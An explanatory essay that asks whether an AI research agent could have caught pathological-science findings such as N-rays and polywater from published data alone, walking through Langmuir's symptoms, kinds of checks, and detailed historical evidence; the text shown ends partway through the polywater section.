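# Could an AI research agent have caught N-rays, polywater, cold fusion and other false findings from published data alone?

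## Pathological science and the ways of checking a claim

The American chemist Irving Langmuir used the term "pathological science" for honest research that keeps reporting an effect that does not exist. The best-known examples come from physics and chemistry. In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced N-rays, a supposed new form of radiation. In the 1960s Soviet chemists reported polywater, supposedly a thicker and denser form of ordinary water. In 1989 Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons at the University of Utah announced cold fusion, a nuclear reaction in a tabletop cell at room temperature. Other kinds of problems have since emerged with psychology findings that failed when other laboratories repeated the studies, and with new materials that an automated laboratory claimed in 2023.

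Critics of these findings sometimes argued from published work and sometimes had to go into a laboratory. How much each approach contributed now matters in practice, because AI systems can read papers and redo calculations at scale, but most cannot operate laboratory instruments.

### Langmuir's talk and the six symptoms

Langmuir (1881–1957) won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1932 and spent most of his career at General Electric's research laboratories. On 18 December 1953 he gave a colloquium at the company's Knolls Atomic Power Laboratory on what he called "the science of things that aren't so". He never published it. The original tape has disappeared, but a disc copy survived among his papers in the Library of Congress. Robert N. Hall of General Electric transcribed the disc, cut some broken or repetitive sentences and added references. The company circulated the transcript as Langmuir's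 *Pathological Science* (1968), and Physics Today printed it as Langmuir and Hall's *Pathological Science* (1989).

Langmuir drew on a few cases, including N-rays, "mitogenetic rays" that living cells were supposed to give off, extrasensory perception and flying saucers. He knew one case firsthand, that of Bergen Davis and Arthur Barnes, physicists at Columbia University who believed that alpha particles captured electrons only at certain sharply defined electron speeds. They measured the effect by counting faint flashes on a screen by eye in a dark room, while an assistant set the voltage that controlled the electrons. When Langmuir visited and had the assistant set voltages unknown to Barnes, Barnes's counts no longer followed the voltage. Langmuir and Hall note that Barnes still published a paper on the effect eight months after the visit. He and Davis did not withdraw the claim until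 1931.

From such cases Langmuir drew six symptoms. They differ a good deal in when, and to whom, they become visible.

| Symptom, in plain words | Where a checker can see it |
|---|---|
| A barely detectable cause produces the largest effect, and a stronger cause does not produce a stronger effect | In the paper, if the authors print measurements at several strengths of the cause; otherwise only in the laboratory |
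| The effect stays close to the limit of detection, or appears only after very many measurements | In the paper, from the method and the statistics |
| The investigators claim great accuracy | In the paper, by setting the stated precision beside the method; whether the apparatus achieved it is a matter for the laboratory |
| The investigators offer fantastic theories that contradict experience | In the paper, read beside textbooks and earlier measurements |
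| The investigators meet criticism with excuses invented on the spot | Only after critics have spoken, and in print only if the replies reach print |
| Supporters grow to about half of those taking sides, then dwindle to almost nobody | Only years later |

A careful reader could therefore look for four of Langmuir's six symptoms on the day a paper appears. Langmuir chose his cases because they had gone wrong, and he did not test his list on research that turned out to be right. Some true discoveries have shown several of the same symptoms, so a match is a reason for suspicion but little more.

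Denis Rousseau, a physical chemist at Bell Laboratories who had worked on polywater, later shortened the list in *Case Studies in Pathological Science* (1992). He kept two traits, an effect that is very weak or statistically marginal and a readiness to disregard accepted theory. He added a third that he thought the most important, which is that the investigator never runs the experiment that could disprove the claim. A reader can see that a paper lacks the obvious control, but only somebody who knows the laboratory can tell whether the investigators avoided it, could not afford it, or ran it and left it out.

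Under the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) rule *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024), it is misconduct to invent data, or to manipulate or omit data in a way that misrepresents the research. The rule expressly excludes honest error. Pathological science is honest error by this standard, since Rousseau traces it to self-delusion in scientists who believe they are working methodically.

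### What a research agent is

A research agent is an AI system that can search the literature, read papers, run calculations and write up what it finds. It combines a large language model, which is a program trained on large amounts of text, with software that lets the model use tools such as a search engine.

*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a minimal version formally. The agent receives a question *q* and has three possible actions: search the web, which returns titles, addresses and short extracts; fetch a page, which returns its content; and stop. It searches and fetches repeatedly until it has a pool of documents *D*, and then writes a report

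*r* = *f*<sub>θ</sub>(*q*, *D*),

where θ stands for the numbers inside the model that training has fixed. The report depends on the question and the documents, but also on whatever the model absorbed in training. For a historical case that matters, since a present-day model has very probably met the story of N-rays already and knows how it ended.

Commercial and open-source agents build on this scheme. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) reports that they increasingly share one loop, in which the agent plans, retrieves, reads, updates its plan and finally combines the material. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* identifies reconciling sources as the hard part. Anyone who checks a surprising claim against older measurements faces the same difficulty.

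Some agents run experiments as well as read. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes forming hypotheses, writing code, running experiments and noticing when a run has failed in its definition. These are computer experiments, such as training a small language model under different settings and comparing the results. In the case studies of *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents completed large literature reviews, ran hundreds of experiments and robustness checks, obtained outside reviews by web and email, and assembled finished papers. People helped only with logistics, such as supplying passwords and fixing a software fault.

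People still direct the work of AI research agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported in September that the company had an "automated research intern", a system that could carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But a researcher had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The company's staff also still decided which ideas and results to pursue.

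For the old cases, the most obvious limit is that an AI research agent has no physical presence, so it cannot distil water, darken a room or stand behind an observer. It also cannot read a notebook that nobody has scanned, although it can ask for a copy if it has an email account.

An agent is also limited by its search, because it can compare a claim only with papers it has found. *TaxoBench* (2026) tested seven agents on gathering the literature of a research topic and compared the papers they found with those that experts had cited. The best agent, built on OpenAI's model o3, found about 21 per cent of the experts' papers. In a re-test, the best of three newer agents found about 25 per cent, mainly because the newer agents listed more papers, including more irrelevant ones. The test is harsher than most real checks, since a refutation may need only one or two decisive papers rather than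 a specialist's whole bibliography. Still, an agent can easily miss a decisive paper in an obscure journal, and one that reports no contrary evidence may simply not have found it.

### Five ways of checking a claim

Suppose a motorist writes in a car club's magazine that a magnet clipped to the fuel line cuts petrol consumption by 20 per cent. He says he drove in the same conditions throughout, and he prints a table of eight tankfuls of 40 litres each. He drove 500 kilometres on each of the four tankfuls without the magnet and 560 kilometres on each of the four with it.

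A *reading check* compares a paper's text, figures, tables and stated method with one another. Here it shows that the motorist drove all four tankfuls without the magnet in January and all four with it in July. The conditions were therefore different, and a car burns more petrol in the cold.

A *literature check* compares the paper with theory and measurements published elsewhere. Nothing in the chemistry of petrol suggests that a small magnet would make it burn better, and a motoring organisation (also invented) has already tested three similar gadgets and found no saving.

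*Recalculation* means computing a result again, from the published numbers or by rerunning a published computation. Forty litres over 500 kilometres is 8.0 litres per 100 kilometres, and over 560 kilometres it is about 7.1. The motorist's table therefore gives a saving of about 11 per cent, not the 20 per cent he claimed.

A *raw-data check* examines records that the authors hold but did not publish. The motorist's fuel receipts might reveal a ninth tankful that he left out as a bad week, driven with the magnet in place but no better than the January ones. In laboratory science, the unpublished records are usually far more extensive. The HHS definition of the research record includes raw data, laboratory notebooks, progress reports and reports of lab meetings, and few readers of a journal article ever see any of these.

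A *new experiment* is any fresh observation of the world, including watching the original team at work. A club member in the passenger seat might notice that the motorist presses the accelerator more gently when he knows the magnet is on. The saving would then be an artefact, an apparent effect that comes from the method of observation, from contamination or from the observer. Langmuir's test at Columbia was a new experiment in this sense, and so was the American physicist Robert W. Wood's visit to Blondlot's laboratory in Nancy in 1904.

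Only the reading check, the literature check and recalculation work from published data alone, and a research agent with a good library can attempt all three. How much they can uncover depends on how much scientists publish. If the motorist had posted his receipts with the article, anyone could have added them up and found the missing tankful. Scientists who deposit their full data with a paper make the same kind of check possible.

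Reproduction means repeating the same analysis on the original data, and replication means testing the same claim on newly collected data. Dividing the motorist's litres by his kilometres again reproduces his fuel consumption figure, while filling the tank and driving another 500 kilometres is part of replicating it. *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (US National Academies, 2019) and *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (Center for Open Science, 2025) use the words this way. Many scientists use them loosely, and the Center, a non-profit that promotes open research, admits that some of its own "Reproducibility projects" collected new data and so were replications.

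An agent that works only from published material can reproduce a result if enough data has been published, but it cannot replicate one. A successful reproduction does not imply that a replication would succeed. For example, the motorist's table could be free of arithmetical errors even if the magnet were useless. A failed replication must also be interpreted carefully because, as the National Academies point out, two honest studies can disagree because of a condition that nobody had recognised as important. It takes further work to find out whether that has happened.

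### Ground for doubt, located error, settled

A check can succeed to different degrees, and much disagreement about whether a false finding "could have been caught" comes from failing to distinguish them.

The weakest success is a ground for doubt, meaning a reason to disbelieve the claim. The literature check on the magnet provides one, because other gadgets have failed and nobody can say why this one should work. A sensible club member therefore doesn't buy it. But she still doesn't know where the motorist's 60 extra kilometres came from, and the same reasoning would have turned her against a magnet that worked for reasons nobody yet understood.

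A located error is a specific mistake that the checker can name. The reading check finds one, the comparison of January with July, and recalculation finds another, the inflated percentage. These are much harder for the motorist to dismiss, but neither shows that the magnet does nothing. Correcting the arithmetic still leaves a saving of 11 per cent. The change of season might explain all of that or half of it, and the checker can't tell which from the printed table because it includes no July tankful driven without the magnet.

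A claim is settled when nearly all specialists consider the question closed. Suppose that ten club members each drive for a month with either a real magnet or a painted piece of wood on the fuel line, without knowing which, and the two groups use the same amount of petrol. The club then loses interest, except for the motorist and perhaps a friend or two. This can happen even if nobody ever finds the error in the original trial. Finding the error also doesn't always end the argument. Settlement depends partly on what people find convincing. If the printed dates had convinced all the members, they would have considered the question closed without another trial.

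Hindsight makes all three degrees look easier to reach than they were. Once the club knows about the painted wood, the January dates seem obviously important. For each historical case, therefore, only material published before the refutation counts, and each argument is given with its date. If the club finished its trial in April and the motoring organisation published its tests in May, those tests are not evidence of what a reader could have known before the trial ended. An objection published at the time is also better evidence than one a historian assembles later from the same pages, because the historian already knows which pages to open.

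## N-rays, 1903 to 1906

Early in 1903 Blondlot, at the University of Nancy in France, was studying whether X-rays have a preferred direction across the beam, as polarised light does. His detector was a tiny electric spark, which looked brighter when pointed in some directions than in others. He announced that X-rays were polarised. Then he noticed that a quartz prism bent whatever was brightening the spark. X-rays were not known to bend in a prism, so on 23 March he announced that he had found a new kind of light, which he later named N-rays, after Nancy.

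A new kind of ray was plausible in 1903. Physicists had discovered X-rays in 1895 and radioactivity in 1896, and many expected more. *A Sense of Crisis* (2012), a history of physics around 1900, lists N-rays with Moser rays, selenic rays and magnetic rays, which other people announced at about the same time and which do not exist either.

Blondlot described his work in short notes to the French Academy of Sciences, which are collected in English in *"N" Rays* (1905). According to the notes, N-rays pass through aluminium, wood and black paper but not through a thin film of water, and they come from gas lamps, the sun, and bricks and pebbles that have lain in the sun. By December 1903 he was also reporting them from bent canes, hardened steel, and a knife from a tomb more than twelve centuries old. His colleague Augustin Charpentier reported that the human body emits them.

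Observers could not see the rays themselves, so they watched something already glowing or dimly lit, such as a small spark or flame, a strip of white paper, or calcium sulphide powder, which glows after exposure to sunlight. In a dark room, they judged whether it grew brighter when the rays fell on it and dimmer when a hand or a sheet of lead blocked them.

### Doubts in Blondlot's own pages

Some of the best evidence against N-rays came from Blondlot himself. On 20 July 1903 he reported two tests that used instruments instead of the eye. He first aimed the rays at a thermopile, which turns heat into an electric current. It registered nothing, although it responded to a candle 12 metres away. Heinrich Rubens, a German physicist with a more sensitive instrument, wrote to him reporting the same result.

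Blondlot then aimed the rays at a platinum wire that a current kept at a dull red heat, and monitored the wire's electrical resistance, which changes with temperature. One degree of warming would have moved his meter fifteen divisions, and he could have noticed a quarter of a division. The meter did not move, so any warming was less than a sixtieth of a degree. Yet the wire still seemed to him to brighten and dim as usual. Blondlot concluded that N-rays make a hot wire brighter without making it hotter. The readings were also consistent with a simpler explanation, that the wire had not brightened at all.

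He also admitted that people differed in what they saw. On 2 November 1903 he wrote that some observers noticed the brightening at once, while others could barely make it out and needed practice. On 29 February 1904 he added that only a person directly in front of the screen would see it brighten. Someone looking from a steep angle would see it darken, so there was no point in showing the experiment to an audience. In the book, he later advised observers to avoid all effort and to see the source "without looking at it", and said that some people never succeed.

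Blondlot's conditions made it very hard for an outsider to contradict him, because anyone who saw nothing might have insensitive eyes or be sitting in the wrong place. An effect at the edge of detection is one of Langmuir's symptoms, although a real effect could be this delicate. Astronomers also look slightly to one side of a faint star to see it.

In November 1903 Blondlot found that a sun-warmed brick made a dim strip of paper look brighter when he held the brick near his eyes and far from the paper. He concluded that N-rays were entering his eyes. But water was supposed to stop N-rays, and the fluids of the eye are more than 98 per cent water. Blondlot reasoned that the small amount of salt in these fluids must make them transparent to the rays. He then tested salt water and reported that the rays passed through a vessel of it 4 centimetres across, while a sheet of wet paper stopped them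 completely.

Blondlot did not consider that the brick might have no effect. The test that saved his theory also depended on someone judging a faint glow, after he had worked out what the result should be. A reader could have seen this weakness in November 1903, because Blondlot set out his reasoning in the order it occurred to him.

The photographs were harder to dismiss. N-rays left no mark on a photographic plate, so Blondlot photographed the spark instead. In the version he published on 22 February 1904, one half of the plate recorded the spark with the rays falling on it and the other half recorded it without them. A sliding frame moved the plate across every five seconds, in time with a metronome, so each half had received ten exposures after 100 seconds. He did this about forty times and reported only one failure, which he blamed on a badly adjusted spark.

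A sceptical reader could find two weaknesses in this procedure. Blondlot adjusted the spark by trial and error until it seemed to respond to N-rays, and the person moving the plate could have known which half was which. These weaknesses are enough to raise suspicion, but they do not explain 39 successes.

### The width of the beam

On 18 January 1904 Blondlot published his most precise results, a set of wavelengths and refractive indices, which measure how strongly a material bends a ray. He placed a lamp behind a wet cardboard screen and let a beam pass through a slit in the screen onto an aluminium prism. He then moved a strip of glowing calcium sulphide across the far side to find where the rays came out. He reported eight beams, with indices from 1.04 to 1.85.

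His printed dimensions allow a check that he did not make. The slit was 5 millimetres wide and stood 14 centimetres from the lamp's filament, so the beam spread over an angle of about 2 degrees. When a beam enters one face of a prism squarely, the prism turns it through the angle

δ = arcsin(*n* sin *A*) − *A*,

where *n* is the refractive index and *A* is the angle of the prism, here 27.25 degrees. An index of 1.36 gives a turn of 11.3 degrees and an index of 1.40 gives 12.6 degrees. Blondlot listed these as two beams. But their centres were only about 1.35 degrees apart and each was at least 2 degrees wide, so they would have overlapped at any distance from the prism.

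The wavelengths raise the same problem more sharply. To measure them, Blondlot passed one of the bent beams through a second slit, 1.5 millimetres wide, and then through a grating, a plate ruled with fine parallel lines. A grating splits a beam into a row of bright fringes. Blondlot located them with a glowing strip only 0.07 millimetres wide, mounted on a swinging arm. For small angles, neighbouring fringes are separated by

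*s* = *R*λ/*d*,

where *R* is the distance from the grating to the strip, λ is the wavelength and *d* is the spacing of the ruled lines. His shortest wavelength in this paper was 0.00815 micrometres, about a seventieth of the wavelength of yellow light. His coarsest grating had 50 lines to the millimetre, so *d* was 20 micrometres.

Blondlot did not report the length of the arm. If it was 30 centimetres, the fringes were about 0.12 millimetres apart. But each fringe was at least as wide as the 1.5-millimetre slit that formed it, so about a dozen would have overlapped. A narrower strip would not have helped, because the blur was in the beam. Blondlot would have needed an arm more than 3.5 metres long to separate the fringes. Even with his longest wavelength and finest grating, he would have needed more than 40 centimetres.

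| | Blondlot's prism experiment, January 1904 | Blondlot's grating experiment, January 1904 | The prism experiment Wood saw, September 1904 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width of slit | 5 mm | 1.5 mm | 2 to 3 mm |
| Width of glowing strip | 1 mm | 0.07 mm | About 0.5 mm |
| Finest detail reported | Beams about 1.35° apart (calculated from his indices) | Fringes about 0.12 mm apart (calculated for a 30 cm arm) | Bright and dark places less than 0.1 mm apart |

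The last column comes from Robert W. Wood's visit to Nancy in September 1904. Wood was surprised that a beam 3 millimetres wide could show detail finer than a tenth of a millimetre. When he asked about it, his hosts said this was one of the astonishing properties of the rays. Blondlot's January paper does not give the figure of a tenth of a millimetre, so someone who had only read the paper could not have used Wood's exact argument, but the angles and slit widths presented the same difficulty.

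Blondlot described separate beams, and evenly spaced fringes that he followed to the tenth on either side of the centre. A defender could argue that a narrow strip can find the edges of even a wide beam, but overlapping fringes would have merged into a broad band, with steps only near its ends.

For the rays of index 1.04, three different gratings gave wavelengths within about 3 per cent of the value Blondlot adopted, and a separate method gave a similar figure. He believed his errors were no more than 4 per cent. Individual readings for another ray differed from the adopted value by 6 or 7 per cent, which is consistent with his estimate if it refers to the final averages. If the apparatus could not separate the fringes, the results probably agreed because the observer knew roughly where the next fringe should be.

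In his note of 29 February 1904, Blondlot claimed even finer precision and reported a second kind of ray, which made a glowing strip darker instead of brighter. The five least-bent beams in his table alternately darken and brighten the strip, and his indices put all five within about 1.6 degrees of one another. If he was still using the 5-millimetre slit at 14 centimetres, each beam was wide enough to cover the positions of all the others. Blondlot called these figures a preliminary indication because the angles were so small.

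These calculations are modern, but they require only school optics, and the January figures were in print eight months before Wood's visit. One of Blondlot's contemporaries raised a different objection, about the eye.

### Lummer and the physiology of the eye

Otto Lummer, a German physicist who studied the light from hot bodies, read a paper on Blondlot's experiments to the German Physical Society on 27 November 1903. Nature printed an English translation, *M. Blondlot's n-Ray Experiments*, on 18 February 1904. He argued that an observer could see many of the reported changes without any N-rays, because of the way the eye works in the dark.

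The retina has two kinds of light-sensitive cell. Cones work in bright light and detect colour, while rods are colour-blind but much more sensitive in dim light. When we look straight at something, we use the fovea, a small central area of the retina that has only cones. A very dim object can therefore look brighter when we look slightly to one side of it, and can even disappear when we look directly at it.

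Lummer applied this to Blondlot's experiments. An observer in a dark room at first sees the faint strip or wire partly with the rods. When somebody puts a hand or a lead sheet in the path of the supposed rays, the observer looks straight at the strip or wire to catch the change, and its image moves onto the fovea. It becomes dimmer and redder, and its outline blurs. When somebody removes the hand or sheet, the observer's gaze relaxes, the observer sees the strip or wire with the rods again, and it brightens.

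Lummer's account closely matched Blondlot's reports. Blondlot had written that a strip of paper darkened and lost its sharp outline when he blocked the rays, and that a reflection in a steel knitting needle turned reddish. He had also stressed that the changes took noticeable time, as they would if the observer's gaze had to shift. Lummer added that Rubens had kept his eyes fixed on the object, so that only the cones were working, and had seen no brightening even with a powerful lamp.

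Lummer based most of this on published literature. He used work that the physiologists Arthur König and Johannes von Kries had published in 1894, and his own 1897 paper on why a slowly heated body looks a ghostly grey before it looks red. None of this literature was about new radiation, so a search for papers on N-rays would not have found it. Someone had to suspect first that the effect came from the observer's eye, and then look up what was known about seeing in the dark. Lummer also had a little evidence that was not in print. He had produced the same illusion before a large audience, and he had a first-hand account of Rubens's observations from Rubens himself.

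He was careful in his claims and said he did not wish, for the present, to dispute that N-rays existed. He claimed to have imitated "a whole set" of Blondlot's experiments, but not all of them, and he admitted that the physiology of the eye could not explain why some materials seemed to transmit the rays and others to block them. He wrote that his remarks would be only of secondary importance if objective instruments proved the effects real. He did not discuss the early photographs, and Blondlot had not yet published the wavelengths or the improved photographic method.

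Lummer also complained that Blondlot never told readers how to use their eyes. Blondlot later advised them to see the source without looking at it. This advice ruled out the fixed gaze Rubens had used when he saw nothing, and it encouraged the kind of vision that Lummer's explanation depended on.

### Failed repetitions and Wood's visit

Rubens, Lummer and many others failed to detect the rays, but this did not end the dispute because Blondlot had already said that some people could not see the effect. A more useful test was whether people who said they saw N-rays could tell when the rays were present.

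Wood made that test and described it in *The n-Rays*, a letter published in Nature on 29 September 1904. He wrote that he had gone doubtful but hoping to be convinced, and that he had watched experiments for three hours or more. He did not name Blondlot or Nancy, but readers could easily guess whom he meant.

Wood's hosts first showed him a spark that was supposed to dim when a hand blocked the rays. Wood saw no change, and they told him his eyes were not sensitive enough. He then asked them to watch the spark's light on a screen and say when he put his hand in the way. They never gave a correct answer. They described the screen as alternately bright and dark while his hand stayed still in the beam, and when he moved it, their reports bore no relation to the movements. Wood does not say how many times he tried this.

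In the prism experiment, he found that removing the prism did not seem to change where the observer saw the bright and dark places. He then asked his hosts to tell from the glowing strip whether he had placed the prism with its edge to the left or to the right. Neither the experimenter nor his assistant got it right in any of three trials, and they blamed fatigue. Three trials is a small number, but someone who could tell nine times out of ten would miss all three only once in a thousand, compared with one time in eight for someone guessing.

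The final test used a steel file, which was supposed to give off N-rays and make a dimly lit clock face easier to see. Wood held the file in front of the observer's face, and the observer reported the usual improvement. Wood then secretly replaced the file with a piece of wood of the same size and shape, and the observer still reported the improvement.

Wood also watched his hosts make a photograph, and he saw things he could not have learned from Blondlot's paper. He estimated that the spark's brightness constantly fluctuated by about 25 per cent. The experimenter moved the plate by hand every five seconds and knew which side was which, so he might unconsciously have held it a fraction of a second longer on one side. An extra half second each time would add 10 per cent to that side's total exposure. Wood did not show that this had happened, but he proposed a test. One person would choose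 between two sealed screens, identical except that one held wet paper and the other dry, and a second person would take a dozen or more photographs without knowing which screen was in place.

Ramsey and Haseman's *An Investigation of N-Rays* (1904) described another possible source of error. The two physicists, working in Indiana, had tried for months to repeat Blondlot's work without success. At one point they thought they had succeeded, because their spark dimmed whenever they swung a lead screen in front of the lamp. When they rearranged the apparatus, the effect reversed. They found that the moving weight was tilting the table very slightly, which changed the vibration of the coil that produced the spark.

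Blondlot's photographic apparatus also moved a lead screen back and forth near a delicate spark, so something similar could have affected his plates. But he reported varying the setup, for example with a zinc screen that he believed N-rays could pass through, and nobody has shown that tilting caused his results. Ramsey and Haseman suspected that the French physicists were mistaken but found it hard to believe that scientists of such reputation would publish something they were not certain of.

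### The story of the prism

Later accounts of the affair centre on the missing prism. MIT Libraries (2011) says that Wood pocketed a piece of the apparatus without Blondlot's knowledge. According to *September 1904*, published by the American Physical Society (APS), Wood secretly removed the prism and asked Blondlot to repeat the measurement, and Blondlot insisted that he saw the same pattern. Wood's letter does not mention a pocket or a request to repeat the measurement. Wood wrote only that he later found that removing the prism made no apparent difference, and that they were in a dark room. The only substitution he explicitly said he concealed was replacing the file with the wood.

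Other details have changed in later accounts. Wood wrote that he made the trip because of other physicists' failures and the flow of remarkable new papers, but Tes says in *Historic Blunders* that the journal *Nature* arranged it. Langmuir and Hall have Blondlot say that N-rays do not follow the ordinary laws of science. Wood's letter contains only a brief remark about inexplicable properties, which he does not attribute to anyone.

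In *The Theatre of the Blind* (1993), the sociologist Malcolm Ashmore objected that the accepted story treats Wood's account as a plain record of what happened but doesn't give Blondlot's reports the same trust. This is a fair criticism of how the story is told, since Wood was a single witness who arrived with doubts, he left out some of his counts, and his letter contains no separate record from his hosts.

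The objection is a much weaker defense of N-rays, because Wood's letter was not the only evidence against them. Blondlot's own instruments had detected nothing, Rubens and others had failed to see the effect, and Lummer had a detailed explanation for much of what the successful observers saw. Wood's main contribution was to test those observers directly.

### What a reader could have known by February 1904

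An agent that judged N-rays by counting papers would have reached the wrong answer. *A selected history of expectation bias in physics* puts the total at roughly 300 papers by 100 scientists and doctors between 1903 and 1906, and APS credits Blondlot with 26. Not all of these papers were confirmations. Piper's 1904 review of 38 N-ray publications, for example, includes Lummer's criticism. But supporters wrote most of what was in print. More than four fifths of the roughly 90 entries in Ramsey and Haseman's bibliography come from the French Academy's proceedings, and most of their titles announce new properties or sources of the rays. Many of these papers relied on the same kind of faint glow, so they could share one mistake.

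A research agent that closely read the physics and physiology journals up to the end of February 1904 could have done much better. It would have had strong grounds for doubt from July 1903, when Blondlot's instruments failed to register what he saw by eye. It could also have found errors. Lummer had named one that explained much of the visual evidence, and Blondlot could not have measured his wavelengths the way he described, given the widths of his slits.

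A reader could suspect the procedure used to make the photographs, but someone had to watch the spark and the moving plate to see how unreliable they were. The claim that some people had unusually sensitive eyes also had to be tested on those people.

*A Sense of Crisis* dates the consensus that N-rays do not exist to 1905, and according to APS, almost nobody believed in them within months of Wood's letter. Lummer's paper had no such effect. Ramsey and Haseman list about 20 N-ray papers in the French Academy's proceedings from before Lummer's paper appeared in Nature, and more than 50 from the next five months.

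## Polywater, 1962 to 1973

In 1962 Nikolai Fedyakin, a chemist in the Soviet city of Kostroma, reported that water sealed in very fine glass tubes slowly separated into two liquids, one denser than the other. According to Penny's *Nothing but a Dirty Film?* (1990), the tubes were about 0.003 millimetres wide, and after a month some held a new column of liquid about 1.5 millimetres long. Such a column weighs roughly a hundredth of a microgram.

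Boris Deryagin, a prominent physical chemist in Moscow, took over the research and found a faster method. His group put freshly drawn capillaries, hair-thin tubes of glass or quartz, in a sealed chamber with water. They pumped out most of the air and let water vapour condense inside the tubes. Within hours, some of the tubes contained a few millimetres of a thick, oily liquid. The condensed liquid should have been very pure water, because salts normally stay behind when water evaporates.

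In September 1969, Physics Today's *Spectra Suggest Anomalous Water is a Stable Polymer of H2O* reported that this "anomalous water" had a density of up to 1.4 grams per cubic centimetre, solidified at −40 °C or below into a glass instead of ice, and survived heating to 500 °C. Deryagin had described it at a conference in Nottingham in 1966, and British and American laboratories soon made their own. Slate (2013) reports that Robert Stromberg of the US National Bureau of Standards needed only about 18 hours to grow a batch, and that Popular Science later printed instructions for readers. Many people who looked for N-rays had failed to detect them. Plenty of laboratories could make anomalous water, but they disagreed about what it was.

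### Why Lippincott's group proposed a polymer

Stromberg and his colleague Warren Grant worked with Ellis Lippincott, a spectroscopist at the University of Maryland. They named the substance "polywater" in a paper published in Science on 27 June 1969. Their evidence was mainly infrared spectra. An infrared spectrum shows which frequencies of infrared light a sample absorbs, usually in wavenumbers, the number of waves per centimetre (cm⁻¹). Each kind of chemical bond absorbs at characteristic wavenumbers, so the pattern of absorption bands helps chemists identify a substance. The group also recorded Raman spectra, which give related information from how laser light changes frequency when it scatters.

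The spectra looked very different from those of ordinary water and often lacked some of its usual bands. The group then looked for impurities. Physics Today reported that two kinds of chemical analysis found none, that a microprobe (an instrument that identifies elements with an electron beam) found no significant silicon and only traces of sodium, and that the spectra showed no sign of silica gel, oils or greases. If the sample contained only hydrogen and oxygen, the strange spectra had to come from a new arrangement of those atoms.

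Polywater's spectrum was similar to those of compounds such as potassium hydrogen fluoride, in which a hydrogen atom sits between two other atoms and bonds strongly to both. Because of this similarity, the group proposed that water molecules had joined into sheets of hexagons or branching chains, with the oxygen atoms 0.23 nanometres apart instead of the usual 0.28.

One of their figures shows how much the argument depended on the purity of the sample. They did not weigh polywater to find its density. They measured its refractive index, *n*, as 1.48 and assumed that each water molecule bends light to the same extent in polywater as in ordinary water. On that assumption, density is proportional to

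(*n*² − 1)/(*n*² + 2).

This expression equals 0.206 for ordinary water, which has an index of 1.333, and 0.284 for an index of 1.48. The ratio gives a density of about 1.38, close to the 1.39 they reported. Their arithmetic was sound, but the calculation would have meant little if the substance was not made of water molecules.

### Objections from theory and earlier papers

Deryagin had suggested in 1966 that polywater was more stable than ordinary water. Critics asked why any ordinary water was left if that was true. In October 1969, the physicist Frank Donahoe warned in Nature that escaped polywater might convert the oceans. Several scientists replied that if it could, polywater formed in natural cracks and crevices would already have done so.

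Deryagin answered that the change could be extremely slow, just as diamond lasts even though it is less stable than graphite. But polywater formed overnight in a quartz tube, and quartz is one of the most common minerals on Earth. In 1970 the chemist Joel Hildebrand objected that water and silica, the material of quartz, had been in contact for millions of years. This is a strong reason for disbelief, although a defender could still say that a freshly drawn tube has an unusual surface.

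Other critics suspected that the glass had contaminated the water. *Polywater* (Manning, Adams and colleagues, 1972), a review and set of experiments by Canadian government scientists, recounts that in 1770 Lavoisier showed that the "earth" supposedly formed from water was dissolved glass. Cherkin suggested in Nature in 1969 that anomalous water was a dispersion of silica. Deryagin replied that quartz dissolves in water only to about 0.02 per cent and that anomalous water kept its properties when he distilled it. The solubility argument was serious, since so little silica could hardly make water 40 per cent denser. The distillation argument was weaker, because Heitmann had reported in 1964 that a silica sol, a suspension of very fine silica particles, can also distil.

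Two groups that had tried to make polywater noticed that nobody had used the same capillary for more than one sample. They suspected that the first use removed something from the tube's surface, leaving none for a second sample. When Physics Today asked Lippincott about this, he said that using new tubes had simply been convenient and that he saw no reason why an old one would not work. AI reviewers often overlook omissions such as this missing test.

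In 1962 Deryagin and Fedyakin had reported that acetone, too, formed an unusually viscous liquid in capillaries, and in 1965 Deryagin's group reported the same for methanol and acetic acid. But acetone molecules do not form hydrogen bonds with one another, so they could not link up in the way Lippincott proposed for water. Manning and colleagues point this out and suggest that acetone might instead have reacted on the glass. Anyone who compared the 1965 and 1969 papers could have seen the difficulty. The liquid described in the 1962 paper also behaved as many gels do. Its viscosity fell to normal when the experimenters pushed it back and forth through the tube, and it thickened again over the next day.

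None of these objections showed what was in any particular tube, and the samples were too small for ordinary chemical analysis. Brian Pethica, whose group at Unilever had repeated some of Deryagin's work, warned in Nature in April 1969 that nobody could tell a new form of water from an impure solution until larger amounts became available. Manning and colleagues later made a similar liquid in bulk and found about 0.1 per cent solid matter, of which 5 to 10 per cent was silicon. A one-microgram sample of that liquid would contain at most a tenth of a billionth of a gram of silicon, so little that a chemist could easily miss it and report the sample as pure.

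### The bands and the library search

Lippincott's 1971 report to his sponsors, *Anomalous Water and Other Polymeric Materials*, lists the main infrared bands of polywater as 1595, 1410 and 1360 cm⁻¹. His group had attributed the strongest, at 1595, to hydrogen held between two oxygen atoms. But carboxylates, the salts of organic acids, also absorb strongly near 1595. They include ordinary soap, the acetates formed from vinegar and the lactates in sweat. Each contains a group of one carbon and two oxygen atoms that vibrates in two main ways, producing one band near 1600 and another near 1400.

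| Substance | Bands near 1600 cm⁻¹ | Bands between 1280 and 1460 cm⁻¹ |
|---|---|---|
| Polywater | 1595 | 1410, 1360 |
| Carboxylates in general | 1510 to 1650 | 1280 to 1400 |
| Sodium oleate, a soap | 1560 | 1440 |
| Sodium bicarbonate | 1625, and stronger-wavenumber bands at 1665 and 1690 | 1300, and a weak band at 1460 |
| Sodium carbonate | None | 1440 |

The carboxylate figures come from 911 Metallurgist's *IR Infrared Absorption Bands of Carboxylate*, a modern guide, and the carbonate and bicarbonate figures come from Lippincott's report. Polywater's bands at 1595 and 1360 cm⁻¹ fall well inside the carboxylate ranges. Its band at 1410 is 10 cm⁻¹ too high, but the range is approximate, and sodium oleate's own band at 1440 is further outside it. Bicarbonate fits less well because its nearest strong band to 1595 is 30 cm⁻¹ away, and carbonate has no band near 1595.

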